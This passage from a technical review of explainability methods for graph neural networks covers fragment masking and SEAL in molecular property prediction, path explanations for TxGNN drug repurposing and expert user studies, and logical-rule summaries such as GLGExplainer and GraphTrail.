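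Substructure masking scores a whole fragment directly instead of adding up atom scores. The program hides the fragment and runs the model again, as in substructure mask explanation (SME), a method from 2023. In *A Framework for Evaluating Explainable AI in Antimicrobial Drug Discovery*, Onawole, Blaskovich and Zuegg do this for a GNN that predicts whether compounds act against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. They set the features of the fragment's atoms to zero and subtract the new probability of activity from the old one. If the probability falls from 0.85 to 0.40, the fragment scores 0.45. They call scores above 0.1 positive and those below −0.1 negative.

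The result also depends on where the program cuts the molecule. Many methods use BRICS, a set of 16 rules for cutting bonds that chemists know how to make in the laboratory, so a BRICS fragment is often a real building block that a chemist could replace. But in BACE, the feature that a chemist would name first lies across one of these bonds. This feature was in 52% of the 148 test molecules, and BRICS cut through it every time, so no method that scores BRICS fragments could have marked it as one unit.

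### How SEAL limits message passing

Fragment scores have a further problem when the model is an ordinary GNN. Message passing carries information from one fragment into the next, so a score for one ring may partly reflect the group beside it. Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025), in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, changed the network itself. Their model, SEAL, cuts each molecule with an extended version of BRICS that also separates side chains from rings. It then uses different weights for messages within a fragment and messages between fragments:

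$$h_i' = W h_i + W_{\text{intra}} \max_{j \in N_{\text{in}}(i)} h_j + W_{\text{inter}} \max_{j \in N_{\text{out}}(i)} h_j.$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of atom $i$, $N_{\text{in}}(i)$ contains its neighbours in the same fragment, and $N_{\text{out}}(i)$ contains its neighbours in other fragments. During training, a penalty makes the weights between fragments costly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert W_{\text{inter}}^{(l)} \rVert_1.$$

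$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual prediction error, and the second term adds up the absolute values of the between-fragment weights in every layer $l$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes these weights closer to zero. Musiał and colleagues choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't make predictions significantly worse.

After message passing, SEAL adds up the atom vectors in each fragment. A small network turns each total into a single number $c_k$, the fragment's contribution, and the prediction is the sum of all the contributions plus a constant $b$:

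$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{k} c_k.$$

Suppose SEAL predicts the solubility of a molecule with four fragments, as the base-10 logarithm of moles per litre. With invented numbers, the calculation could be:

| Part of the prediction | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 |
| Benzene ring | −1.1 |
| Chlorine atom | −0.6 |
| Hydroxyl group | +0.5 |
| Carboxylic acid group | +0.9 |
| **Predicted log solubility** | **−2.3** |

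A value of −2.3 corresponds to about 0.005 moles per litre. Going by the table, removing the acid group would lower the prediction by 0.9, to −3.2. This is exactly right if the weights between fragments are zero, because the other contributions then can't depend on the acid. If the weights are not zero, the ring's value of −1.1 may include information about the acid. Removing the acid could then change the ring's contribution to −1.4, and the prediction would fall to −3.5.

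For SEAL's solubility model, Musiał and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ up to 2 and selected 0.0001, the weakest penalty other than zero. The fragments' contributions still add up to the prediction, but each one may depend on neighbouring fragments.

SEAL also cannot mark anything smaller than a fragment. In a test where the right answer was a single boron atom, it often highlighted a larger group because the rules for splitting molecules had left the boron inside that group.

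### The chemists' votes

Musiał and colleagues asked chemists to compare SEAL's explanations with those of other methods. All the participants had at least a master's degree in chemistry, but the paper doesn't give their number. They answered 19 questions, each about a different randomly selected compound. Each question read "Which explanation best highlights the atoms that contribute most to increasing the solubility", followed by a reference to the compound.

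Each question showed the compound and nine versions of it with important atoms in red. One version came from SEAL and one each from GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients, Saliency, InputXGradient, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation. The other two were controls, one marking random atoms and the other random BRICS fragments. Every version marked about half the atoms. The order was random and the methods' names were hidden. If two methods marked the same atoms, an extra random version replaced the duplicate.

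Musiał and colleagues measured each method's share of the votes on each question. SEAL received the most votes in 14 of the 19 questions. Random choice would have put it first in about two, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The researchers report five wins for Deconvolution and Integrated Gradients, three for InputXGradient and none for the other methods. The wins add up to more than 19, perhaps because methods with identical drawings shared a win.

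The chemists clearly preferred SEAL's drawings, perhaps partly because SEAL tends to mark complete groups. It gives every atom in a fragment the same score, while methods that score single atoms can leave half a ring unmarked. Chemists might prefer complete groups even when they are the wrong ones. The two random controls could help to test this. If random fragments received many more votes than random atoms, that preference alone would explain part of SEAL's success. Musiał and colleagues do not discuss that comparison.

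The task also required no knowledge of the model. Musiał and colleagues told the chemists to judge only plausibility, which they could do from what they already knew, such as that hydroxyl groups usually make a compound more soluble. The study therefore supports the claim that SEAL's explanations look right to chemists, but it did not test whether they help chemists predict the model's output or design a better compound.

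An earlier study at the drug company Bayer had a similar limitation. In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) tried to make atom heatmaps cleaner by changing how the GNN was trained. One change made the dimensions of the atom vectors overlap less, and the other made each prediction depend on fewer of them. They trained GNNs with and without these changes on measurements of properties such as solubility and melting point, then asked medicinal chemists which heatmaps they preferred. The chemists significantly favoured those from the changed models. But if experts disagree about which atoms matter for a property, a majority vote is weak evidence even that a heatmap is plausible.

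Researchers can also use chemists' opinions to train a model. *Explainable Molecular Property Prediction* (2024) presents a language model trained so that its explanations match chemists' annotations. We would learn little about such a model from a later vote by chemists, because it was trained to show what they expect to see.

*MolExplain* (Dhararag and Cashman, 2026) comes closer to real design work. Its web tool predicts whether a ring-shaped peptide can cross a cell membrane and colours the regions that help or hinder it. The user edits the molecule and reruns the prediction. In the paper's example, the tool gave a peptide a 42% chance of being permeable and coloured several nitrogen atoms blue, meaning unfavourable. After the user added methyl groups to all the backbone nitrogens over several rounds, the predicted chance rose to 93.4%.

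This is a demonstration by the tool's designers, using a model based on lists of molecular patterns instead of a GNN. Nobody made the new peptide, so its permeability has not been measured. Adding methyl groups to these nitrogens was already an established strategy, so a chemist might have tried it without the colours. Still, researchers could use this loop of editing and predicting again in a user study, comparing how quickly chemists find a better compound with and without the heatmap.

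### When contributions do not add up

Colouring a molecule can lead readers to treat each part's contribution as a separate amount that can be removed or replaced. This is only safe if the parts act independently. Suppose a model predicts an activity of 1 for a molecule with groups A and B, and 0 for the same molecule with neither group. Three different rules could produce these predictions.

| Rule | Both groups | Without A | Without B |
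|---|---|---|---|
| Each group adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both groups are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either group is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Masking one group at a time gives each group a score of 0.5, 1 or 0, depending on the rule. Under the third rule, both groups look irrelevant, although the molecule needs one of them to be active. SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding each feature over all possible orders, gives both groups 0.5 under all three rules. The SHAP drawings would therefore be identical, but removing group A would halve the activity, destroy it or change nothing, depending on the rule.

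In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction*, Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025) made this objection and tested models on a task where the parts clearly interact. They labelled compounds by whether they matched a pharmacophore, a set of features that a drug needs at particular positions in space to bind to its target. For the protein CDK2, the pharmacophore had five features, including two aromatic rings. They then slightly altered matching molecules so that the molecules no longer fitted the pharmacophore.

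With the distance between the two rings changed, the models gave the wrong answer in about half of the CDK2 cases. Explanations for one of the models, which was not a GNN, still highlighted both rings. The colours probably reflected that model accurately, since it had learned that the rings matter but not how far apart they should be. A chemist would see two important rings, with no warning that changing the distance between them could ruin the drug.

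Coloured atoms can mislead even when the property is a simple sum. Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, trained models on a version of logP, a measure of how strongly a compound prefers oil to water, that adds a fixed value for each atom. In one molecule, their random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted the total almost perfectly but gave a furan ring a negative contribution. This happened only because of a charged ring next to it, and when Rasmussen and colleagues removed the charge, the furan ring's contribution became positive. The model had learned interactions between parts of the molecule that the property does not have, so the ring's colour was not a reliable guide to furan rings in general.

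SEAL partly answers this objection by making the model's prediction a sum of fragment contributions. If the weights between fragments are zero, the contributions describe the model exactly. But such a model can't represent a rule in which two distant fragments are both necessary, so it can mispredict compounds that follow one. On a set of compounds that may inhibit a liver enzyme, SEAL with a strong penalty scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 for an ordinary GNN. Musiał and colleagues argue that fragments often contribute additively to binding and that this is enough to guide many design decisions. Additivity may hold for solubility, but the ring distances in the paper by Sułek and colleagues are a clear counterexample. Tomasz Danel is an author of both papers.

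He also co-wrote a more direct reply. In *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues argue that marking a fragment as important offers limited insight, and that chemists need to know how they could change it. Their program removes the atoms that an explainer has marked and fills the gap with realistic alternatives. One version uses fragments that occur next to the same kinds of atoms in a chemical database. The GNN then makes a prediction for each complete new molecule.

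Suppose a model gives a molecule a 95% chance of blocking hERG, and replacing one of its rings in three different ways changes this to 90%, 80% and 15%. The chemist now has a specific candidate to consider, the molecule with the 15% chance. The contributions don't need to add up, because the model evaluates each whole molecule.

Janisiów and colleagues also found a weakness in masking by setting features to zero. They took pairs of molecules that shared a part and hid everything else, so a perfect mask would have made the two predictions equal. For the simplest type of pair, zeroing features reduced the average difference only from 2.81 to 2.08, because the hidden atoms and bonds remained in the graph. Replacing the hidden parts with fragments from the database lowered it to 1.68, although this worked for only 88% of the pairs.

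An explainer must still choose where to make the replacement. If either of two chemical groups is enough to produce the prediction, replacing only one leaves it unchanged, and the chemist may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The new percentages are also only predictions, and Sułek and colleagues' models often failed on this kind of small change. A study could show chemists a molecule and three modified versions, and ask which version the model predicts to be most soluble. Some chemists would see fragment colours on the original, and others would see the model's predictions for different replacements at the same place.

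## Do path diagrams help experts judge drug predictions?

Drug repurposing is the search for new uses of existing drugs. Thalidomide, originally a drug for morning sickness, became a treatment for a complication of leprosy in 1964 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer, in 2006. Most such discoveries have happened by luck. GNNs allow a more systematic search by predicting which edges between drugs and diseases are missing from a medical knowledge graph.

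Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, trained a GNN called TxGNN on a graph of 123,527 nodes and about 8 million edges. The nodes include drugs, proteins, biological processes and 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. TxGNN computes a vector $h$ for every node by message passing. It then estimates the probability that drug $j$ treats disease $i$ as

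$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\sum_k h_{i,k}\, w_k\, h_{j,k}\big)},$$

where training sets the weights $w$. Ranking drugs by $p$ produces a list of candidates, but testing even one of them in the laboratory and the clinic is expensive. Experts have to choose a few, and a bare probability gives them nothing to check.

A path explanation gives experts a chain of recorded facts between the drug and the disease. An earlier version of the work, *Zero-shot prediction of therapeutic use with geometric deep learning and clinician centered design* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2023), found that diseases are on average 2.70 steps from their standard drugs in the graph and only 3.35 steps from randomly chosen drugs. Short chains therefore also link many diseases to drugs that don't treat them, and the explainer has to find the chains that affected the model's prediction.

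### From a mask to a chain

TxGNN's explanations come from GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, developed for language tasks. Like GNNExplainer, it masks edges and checks whether the prediction survives. The difference is that a small extra network $g$ decides which messages are necessary. For the message $m_{uv}$ from node $u$ to node $v$, it computes

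$$z_{uv} = g(h_u, h_v, m_{uv}), \qquad \tilde{m}_{uv} = z_{uv}\, m_{uv} + (1 - z_{uv})\, b.$$

If $z_{uv}$ is 1, the message stays; if it is 0, a learned standard message $b$ replaces it. TxGNN averages messages, so simply deleting one would give the others more weight. Training makes $g$ replace as many messages as possible while keeping the model's output within a set distance of the original.

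Schlichtkrull and colleagues train $g$ on many examples and apply it to new ones. GNNExplainer searches separately for each prediction, so it can find a tiny subgraph that happens to give the right answer even if the model relied on much more. They call this hindsight bias and demonstrate it with a model that decides whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. The correct explanation is all the black and blue edges, because the model has to compare the two counts. GNNExplainer kept a single black edge in one example, and across the whole test it found only 16.8% of the relevant edges. GraphMask found all of them, and 98.8% of the edges it marked were relevant.

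In TxGNN, the extra network gives each edge an importance score between 0 and 1. The program then displays chains that connect the drug to the disease through edges with scores above 0.5.

One of these chains concerns a rare disease called NSIAD, in which a mutation in the gene AVPR2 makes the body retain too much water. TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite among the top five drugs for it, with this explanation:

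amyl nitrite – NPR1 – congestive heart failure – AVPR2 – NSIAD

Suppose the four edges have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The chain appears at a threshold of 0.5. If the user raises the threshold to 0.65 to see fewer chains, the edge between heart failure and AVPR2 disappears, and so does the whole chain.

The biological argument is that NPR1 helps the body excrete water, so a drug that increases its activity might compensate for the faulty AVPR2. Heart failure connects the two genes because it also involves fluid retention and is associated with both. But the chain contains only part of this argument, so the expert has to supply the rest. The chain shows that amyl nitrite acts on NPR1, but not whether the drug increases or decreases its activity. Two genes can also be associated with the same disease without affecting each other.

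### What drug experts wanted to see

The display of chains in TxGNN grew out of DrugExplorer, a tool that Wang, Huang and colleagues presented in 2022 in *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*. They began with a prototype for COVID-19 that showed GNNExplainer's output, and redesigned it after feedback from biomedical experts.

The experts usually explained a drug by following its effects through the body. For instance, ibuprofen relieves pain by inhibiting COX, which the body needs to make prostaglandins that contribute to pain. In a knowledge graph, this becomes the path ibuprofen – COX – arachidonic acid pathway – pain. Wang and colleagues considered two other formats. A list of important neighbours of the drug and the disease doesn't show how the two are connected. A subgraph may contain the right path, but the reader has to find it among the other edges.

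Experts also think about drugs in groups that work in similar ways. DrugExplorer therefore has a display called MetaMatrix, a table with one column per drug and one row per meta-path, which is a type of path such as "drug – protein – disease". Each cell contains the number of paths of that type. Opening a row lists the paths themselves, as in this simplified example for depression:

| | Clozapine | Clomipramine |
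|---|---|---|
| **drug – protein – disease** | **2** | **1** |
| through the protein HTR2C | 1 | 1 |
| through the protein HTR7 | 1 | 0 |

Users can see at once that the two drugs share a target and that clozapine has an additional one. They can also hide types of path they find unconvincing, such as those connecting a drug and a disease through two proteins that are both absent from the same part of the body.

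A path made of associations can look the same whether a drug helps or harms, as in Wang and colleagues' demonstration. The drugs that the model suggested for Alzheimer's disease included pergolide and orphenadrine, which doctors use for Parkinson's disease. The display showed several paths from these drugs to Alzheimer's, although some studies advise against giving them to Alzheimer's patients. Readers needed outside knowledge to notice the problem.

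### Twelve experts and sixteen predictions

Wang and colleagues then ran one of the few performance studies of GNN explanations. The participants were five practising physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. None knew about the project beforehand. Each participant saw 16 predictions, 12 of them correct, and judged whether the drug could treat the disease. They saw four predictions in each of four formats: paths, a subgraph, a list of nodes, or only the model's confidence score. GraphMask supplied the content of all three kinds of explanation, so the study mainly compares ways of presenting it.

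| Format | Correct decisions | Confidence (1 to 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 79% | 3.5 | 58 seconds |
| Subgraph | 67% | 3.2 | 92 seconds |
| List of nodes | 54% | 2.7 | 93 seconds |
| Confidence score only | 54% | 2.4 | 18 seconds |

Participants were significantly more accurate and confident with paths than with the node list or the score alone. They were significantly faster with paths than with the subgraph, but not significantly more accurate or confident. They spent five times as long on the node list as on the score alone, yet their decisions were no more accurate.

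Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper on TxGNN reports that explanations raised accuracy by 46% ($p = 0.044$) and confidence by 49% ($p = 0.004$) in a study with 192 trials. This is almost certainly the same experiment as the first, not a second one that confirms it. The participants match in number, sex, average age and profession, both papers have 16 predictions with 12 correct, and a rise from 54% to 79% is an increase of 46%. The 192 trials cover all four formats, so the comparison of paths with the bare score rests on 48 decisions for each, of which 38 were right with paths and 26 with the bare score. That is a large difference, but it comes from 12 people, and the p-value for accuracy is only just below the usual limit of 0.05.

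Participants' opinions were favourable too. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Without explanations, eight of the 12 did not want to rely on the predictions. (Huang and colleagues give this as 75%, which would be nine people.)

The interviews with ten of the participants are more informative than the ratings. One physician called the explanations "useful but somehow abstract", and five people wanted more biomedical detail about the nodes and edges. A researcher said that a path through a protein and a biological pathway could be strong evidence, but only if they knew what the protein did in that pathway. Three participants found the differences between the diagrams and real biology confusing. For example, a thicker line meant that an edge was more important to the model, but it was easy to mistake for a stronger biological effect.

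Doing the task also changed some participants' preferences. During the tutorial, the same researcher thought the subgraph was much better than the other formats, and a preference study that ended there would have recorded that answer. After judging the 16 predictions, however, the researcher preferred paths and said the subgraph was "just more visually appealing".

### Did the paths make people accept wrong predictions?

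Since 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, someone who accepted all of them would have scored 75%. The experts did much worse than this with the bare score and only slightly better with paths. They may have become better at telling good predictions from bad ones, or they may have just accepted more predictions.

The published results combine decisions about correct and wrong predictions, so they can't show whether path diagrams help experts judge them. If each format had the same mix, it covered 36 decisions about correct predictions and 12 about wrong ones. The two invented scenarios below both match the reported totals.

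| | Scenario A: better judgement | Scenario B: more acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted, score only → paths | 20 → 28 of 36 | 16 → 35 of 36 |
| Wrong predictions rejected, score only → paths | 6 → 10 of 12 | 10 → 3 of 12 |
| Right decisions in total | 26 → 38 of 48 | 26 → 38 of 48 |
| Accuracy if only one prediction in ten were correct | 51% → 83% | 79% → 32% |

The last row matters because a real list of candidates may contain far more wrong predictions than the study did. Path explanations would be very valuable for such a list in scenario A but seriously harmful in scenario B.

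There is some indirect evidence for each. Wang and colleagues saw no blind trust. All the participants said they consulted their own knowledge first, and most used the explanation to check a decision they had already made. They also trusted some paths more than others. Five described "drug – protein – disease" as strong evidence, while one said a path through a body part was closer to correlation than causation. On the other hand, Huang and colleagues report that explanations significantly increased confidence in the *correct* predictions, but they give no matching figure for the wrong ones. They also write that paths helped experts "identify failure points", but the combined accuracy figures do not establish this.

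Four wrong predictions are too few for a firm answer, but counting how many of them people accepted in each format would be an easy and useful reanalysis.

The study also had no group that saw random paths, so any chain of true facts might have helped just as much.

### More tools, few new tests

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed *HypoChainer* to give users more detail. Before building it, they interviewed four biomedical researchers. One pointed to two genes that the graph labels as involved in cell differentiation, and said their actual roles were probably quite different. HypoChainer adds a large language model that explains the links in a path and helps users turn them into a hypothesis.

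Two of the four researchers later tried the tool on epilepsy drugs, with one of its designers guiding them. After the language model drew their attention to a group of enzymes called HDACs, they noticed a path they had overlooked: entinostat decreases the activity of HDAC1, which interacts with histone H4, which is associated with Huntington's disease. The first link includes the direction of the effect, unlike the one between amyl nitrite and NPR1. The researchers proposed combining HDAC inhibitors with drugs that relieve symptoms. This is a plausible idea to test, but the case study can't show whether the treatment would work.

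Jiang and colleagues also gave 12 graduate students 90 minutes to find promising drugs for haemophilia B. Students succeeded if they narrowed the predictions to fewer than 300 and included at least three of five reference predictions. Four of the six students with HypoChainer succeeded, compared with two of the six who had a simpler version with a language model. A difference this small could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.57$ in Fisher's exact test). Both groups had path explanations, so the experiment doesn't test whether paths help. The students rated the clarity of the paths almost the same in both versions, at 5.3 and 5.0, which suggests that the added explanations did little to make the paths clearer.

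*molIEreVIS* (Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues, March 2026) describes a tool for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. The tool ranks candidates by a weighted sum of four kinds of evidence, such as genetic data and published papers, not with a GNN. Paths appear only in a final step, where users check a candidate against a separate knowledge graph. This use of paths is more modest because nobody has to assume that they explain the ranking.

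Three of the company's experts tried molIEreVIS in individual sessions of about 70 minutes. All thought it would be a valuable addition to their work. They spent most of their free exploration looking at the underlying evidence, and particularly liked having direct access to the publications. One was pleased to find a path that she would otherwise have missed, but two found the path display overloaded. Some pairs have hundreds or thousands of shortest paths, so grouping by type can still leave too much to read. The study collected observations and opinions but did not measure whether the experts chose better candidates.

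XAIPath, from April 2026, has not been tested with people. It finds all the paths up to a certain length between a drug and a disease, runs the GNN on each path alone, and ranks the paths by the resulting score. In *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*, Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026) evaluate the ranking by comparing it with DrugMechDB, a curated database of how drugs work.

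In the basic version, the top path matched the recorded mechanism in 52% of 82 cases. A faster version, which removes very well-connected nodes and groups similar paths, reached 71%. But the faster version could handle only 62 of the cases, and the basic version scored 70% on those 62. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from leaving out difficult cases, although Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues attribute it to better ranking.

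They also show a top-ranked path from the cancer drug capecitabine to the muscle disease DMD that makes no biological sense, and suggest that researchers can discard a candidate in such cases. That may be a reasonable way to save laboratory time, but applying it as a rule is risky, because a senseless path could accurately show how the model reached a correct prediction for a bad reason.

### The model's reason or a fact in the graph?

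Experts can look up each edge of a path in the literature and judge whether the edges together describe a mechanism, but neither check shows that the GNN used that path to make its prediction. In HypoChainer, for example, the paths for drug repurposing come from a separate module trained on curated examples of how drugs work, so they should seem sensible to experts even if the part of the model that makes the predictions used other information.

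Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN's explanations by removing edges. They measured performance with AUPRC, a score for how well a model separates true links from false ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Edges that TxGNN could use | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| All edges | 0.890 |
| Edges with importance above 0.5 (14.9%) | 0.886 |
| Edges with importance below 0.5 (85.1%) | 0.628 |

This is good evidence that GraphMask finds edges the model uses. The model came close to full performance with a small share of the graph, but not with the much larger remainder. GraphMask's importance scores also changed less than those of three other explainers, including GNNExplainer, when the researchers randomly altered the graph.

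However, 14.9% of 8 million edges is about 1.2 million, and a user sees only a few paths. The test supports the mask as a whole but doesn't show whether a particular path was important to a particular prediction.

TxGNN builds one vector from the drug's surroundings in the graph and another from the disease's, then combines them using the formula for $p$. It doesn't follow a path from one to the other, so a path diagram may not show how the model reached its prediction. With two rounds of message passing, for example, heart failure could influence the vectors for both amyl nitrite and NSIAD. One participant in the DrugExplorer study preferred to start from both ends and see how the drug and disease "met in the middle", which is closer to the model's calculation than reading the path from left to right.

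TxGNN also borrows information from similar diseases when it knows little about the one in question. The borrowed share of a disease's vector is

$$c = 0.7\,e^{-0.7n} + 0.2,$$

where $n$ is the disease's number of links. With five links, the share is about 22%. With none, it is 90%. For the neglected diseases that TxGNN is meant to help, a prediction may therefore depend mostly on other diseases, which a path between the drug and the target disease need not include.

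Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues came closer to testing the paths that users see. For 3,480 pairs of drugs and diseases, they removed the top path, which averaged about three edges, and ran XAIPath's GNN again. Its AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.945, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a noticeable drop for so few edges, though some of it may be due to the altered graph itself. Among the ten highest-ranked malaria drugs, removing the path changed the prediction score by as much as 14.12% for one drug and as little as 0.05% for another, whose prediction therefore hardly depended on the path displayed.

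The top paths were also fairly unstable. When the researchers replaced 10% of the graph's edges at random, only 63% of the top paths stayed the same. They didn't compare XAIPath with other explainers because they said no other method produces simple paths, although PaGE-Link had produced them in 2023.

The removal test would be more convincing if it were repeated with other paths of the same length between the same drug and disease. If removing those paths lowered the score just as much, there would be no particular reason to treat the displayed path as the explanation for the prediction. A tool could run this comparison for every prediction and show both results beside the path, giving experts some evidence about the model as well as the biology.

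## Can a graph model's behaviour be summarised as logical rules?

A path from a drug to a disease explains one prediction. To learn how a model makes predictions about drugs in general, an expert would have to read thousands of paths. A logical rule covers many predictions. For example, "a molecule is mutagenic if it contains a nitro group and an aromatic ring" is a claim about every molecule, and anyone can compare it with the GNN's predictions. Such rules combine conditions with AND ($\wedge$), OR ($\vee$) and NOT ($\neg$). Most conditions are about whether a graph contains a concept, which is a group of similar subgraphs treated as one unit.

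### What message passing can express

There is a mathematical reason to expect rules to work at all. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, trace it to a 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues, who matched standard message passing with a language called graded modal logic. A formula in this logic describes a node. It can test the node's own features, and it can count neighbours. For example,

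$$\text{nitrogen} \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 2}\,\text{oxygen}$$

is true of a nitrogen atom with at least two oxygen neighbours, as in a nitro group. Conditions can also be nested, with one round of message passing for each level. "A carbon atom with at least one neighbour that satisfies the formula above" takes two rounds.

For every formula of graded modal logic, there is a GNN that computes it. Conversely, if a standard GNN computes a property of nodes that first-order logic can define, then graded modal logic has a formula for that property. But this result is about which networks can exist, so it doesn't provide the formula for a particular trained network, and a trained network may compute something that first-order logic cannot define.

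Proportions are one such case. The model from earlier sections labels a paper "physics" when more than 60% of its citations are to physics papers, and no single formula can express this for papers with any number of citations. If no paper has more than ten citations, four alternatives are enough:

- at least 1 physics citation and no others
- at least 2 physics citations and at most 1 other
- at least 4 physics citations and at most 2 others
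- at least 5 physics citations and at most 3 others

With up to 100 citations, the same rule needs 40 alternatives, so an exact logical summary of a network that averages its messages can be unreadable.

Message passing also can't tell some shapes apart. In a ring of six identical nodes, every node has two neighbours, and each of those has two neighbours. The same is true of two separate triangles, so a standard GNN computes the same vectors for both. If a rule for such a network mentions triangles, the network must be using something that correlates with triangles in the data, such as how many links each node has.

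A rule that agrees with the network on a thousand test graphs may still fail on the next one. A rule is guaranteed if every graph that meets its conditions gets the stated prediction. Guarantees are easy to obtain when all the weights and features are non-negative, each node adds up its messages, and the activation functions never decrease. Adding nodes and edges can then never lower the output. If a subgraph on its own pushes a class above its threshold, it also does so inside any larger graph, so "contains this subgraph" is a guaranteed rule. This argument fails if nodes average their messages, because one physics citation may be enough to classify a paper as physics on its own but not when averaged with nine citations from other fields. It also fails if there are negative weights, and ordinary training produces plenty of them.

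### From local subgraphs to a formula

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022), in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, presented GLGExplainer as the first method to summarise a trained GNN in Boolean formulas over concepts that it learns itself. It has four steps:

1. **Find subgraphs.** A local explainer, PGExplainer, gives every edge of every graph a weight. The program sorts the weights from high to low and cuts the list at the first drop of at least 40%. Each connected piece that remains is a local explanation.
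2. **Turn them into vectors.** A second, smaller GNN computes one vector for each piece.
3. **Group them.** The program compares each vector with a fixed number of prototypes, which training moves towards the centres of clusters, and assigns the piece to the nearest one. Each cluster is a concept.
4. **Learn a formula.** For each graph, the program lists the concepts that occur in it. A small logic network learns to reproduce the GNN's predictions from these lists, and the program reads one formula per class from it.

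The main test dataset, BAMultiShapes, has 1,000 random graphs, most with added shapes. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of three shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel). GLGExplainer used six concepts, $P_0$ to $P_5$. Its formula for class 1 uses OR to join eight pairs of concepts, such as $P_3 \wedge P_4$, and one single concept, $P_2$.

This formula is shortened. Any concept not listed in an alternative must be absent from the graph, so each of the nine alternatives has six conditions in the full formula. Azzolin and colleagues then looked at typical members of each cluster and rewrote the formula in terms of houses, grids and wheels. One cluster, $P_2$, contained subgraphs with two or more shapes.

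| Data | Concepts | Fidelity on test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 96% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 2 | 81% |
| Contacts in a hospital ward (is this person a doctor or a nurse?) | 4 | 85% |

The fidelity figures are for the small logic network, not the formula extracted from it, although Azzolin and colleagues designed the training to keep the two close.

The most convincing result is that the formula revealed a mistake by the GNN. Graphs with all three shapes belong to class 0, but the rewritten formula put them in class 1, and the GNN had in fact misclassified every such graph in the training data. A method that had only rediscovered how the dataset was built would have put them in class 0.

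The result on molecules is weaker. The formula amounts to "a molecule is mutagenic if it contains NO₂", which is chemically sound. But for this dataset, Azzolin and colleagues replaced the 40% cut-off with the threshold that best matched the known motifs, so prior knowledge of the motifs helped the method find the NO₂ group.

A formula can also have high fidelity when its concepts mix different kinds of subgraph. On BAMultiShapes, validation fidelity was 93% with two concepts and 95% with six, but purity, a score for how uniform the subgraphs within each concept are, was 0.42 with two concepts and 0.84 with six. High fidelity therefore doesn't show that the concepts correspond to shapes a reader would recognise.

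### A two-concept rule on ten molecules

An invented example shows how fidelity works for rules, and how it can differ between the rule as the explainer applies it and the rule as a reader sees it. Suppose an explainer finds two concepts, "nitro group" and "aromatic ring", and produces the rule that the GNN labels a molecule mutagenic if it contains both and harmless otherwise. In molecules 3 and 4, the aromatic ring is pyridine, which has a nitrogen atom in place of one of benzene's carbons. The explainer classifies pyridine as an "aromatic ring", but its printed picture of that concept shows benzene.

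| Molecule | Nitro group | Aromatic ring | GNN's label | Rule with concepts | Rule with printed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | benzene | mutagenic | mutagenic | mutagenic |
| 2 | yes | benzene | mutagenic | mutagenic | mutagenic |
| 3 | yes | pyridine | mutagenic | mutagenic | **harmless** |
| 4 | yes | pyridine | mutagenic | mutagenic | **harmless** |
| 5 | yes | none | mutagenic | **harmless** | **harmless** |
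| 6 | no | benzene | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 7 | no | benzene | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 8 | no | benzene | mutagenic | **harmless** | **harmless** |
| 9 | no | none | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 10 | no | none | harmless | harmless | harmless |

Bold type marks disagreement with the GNN. When the program applies the rule, it agrees with the GNN on eight of the ten molecules, a fidelity of 80%. A chemist who takes the printed pictures literally matches the GNN on only six, or 60%.

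Some papers give both classes equal weight when calculating fidelity, however many graphs each contains. The rule with pictures matches the GNN on two of the six molecules that the GNN classifies as mutagenic and on all four of the others, so its weighted fidelity is $(33\% + 100\%)/2 \approx 67\%$. If the explainer had printed an impossible molecule, the rule would never apply. It would then match the GNN on none of the six and all of the other four, and its weighted fidelity would be 50%.

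The rule's predictions are always compared with the GNN's labels. Even if molecule 5 is actually harmless, as the rule predicts, the prediction counts as an error because the GNN labels the molecule differently.

### From concepts to pictures

In 2024, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues presented *GraphTrail*, which does not use a local explainer. They objected that local explainers do not capture the model as a whole, and that GLGExplainer's formulas varied a lot with the choice of training graphs.

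GraphTrail uses the computation trees from message passing as its concepts. After $L$ rounds, a node's vector depends only on its computation tree, which lists everything that can reach the node in up to $L$ steps. In the toy graph with edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, the tree for A after two rounds has A at the top, B and C below it, then A and C under B, and A, B and D under C. A graph with $n$ nodes has only $n$ such trees but up to $2^n$ subgraphs, so the search is much smaller.

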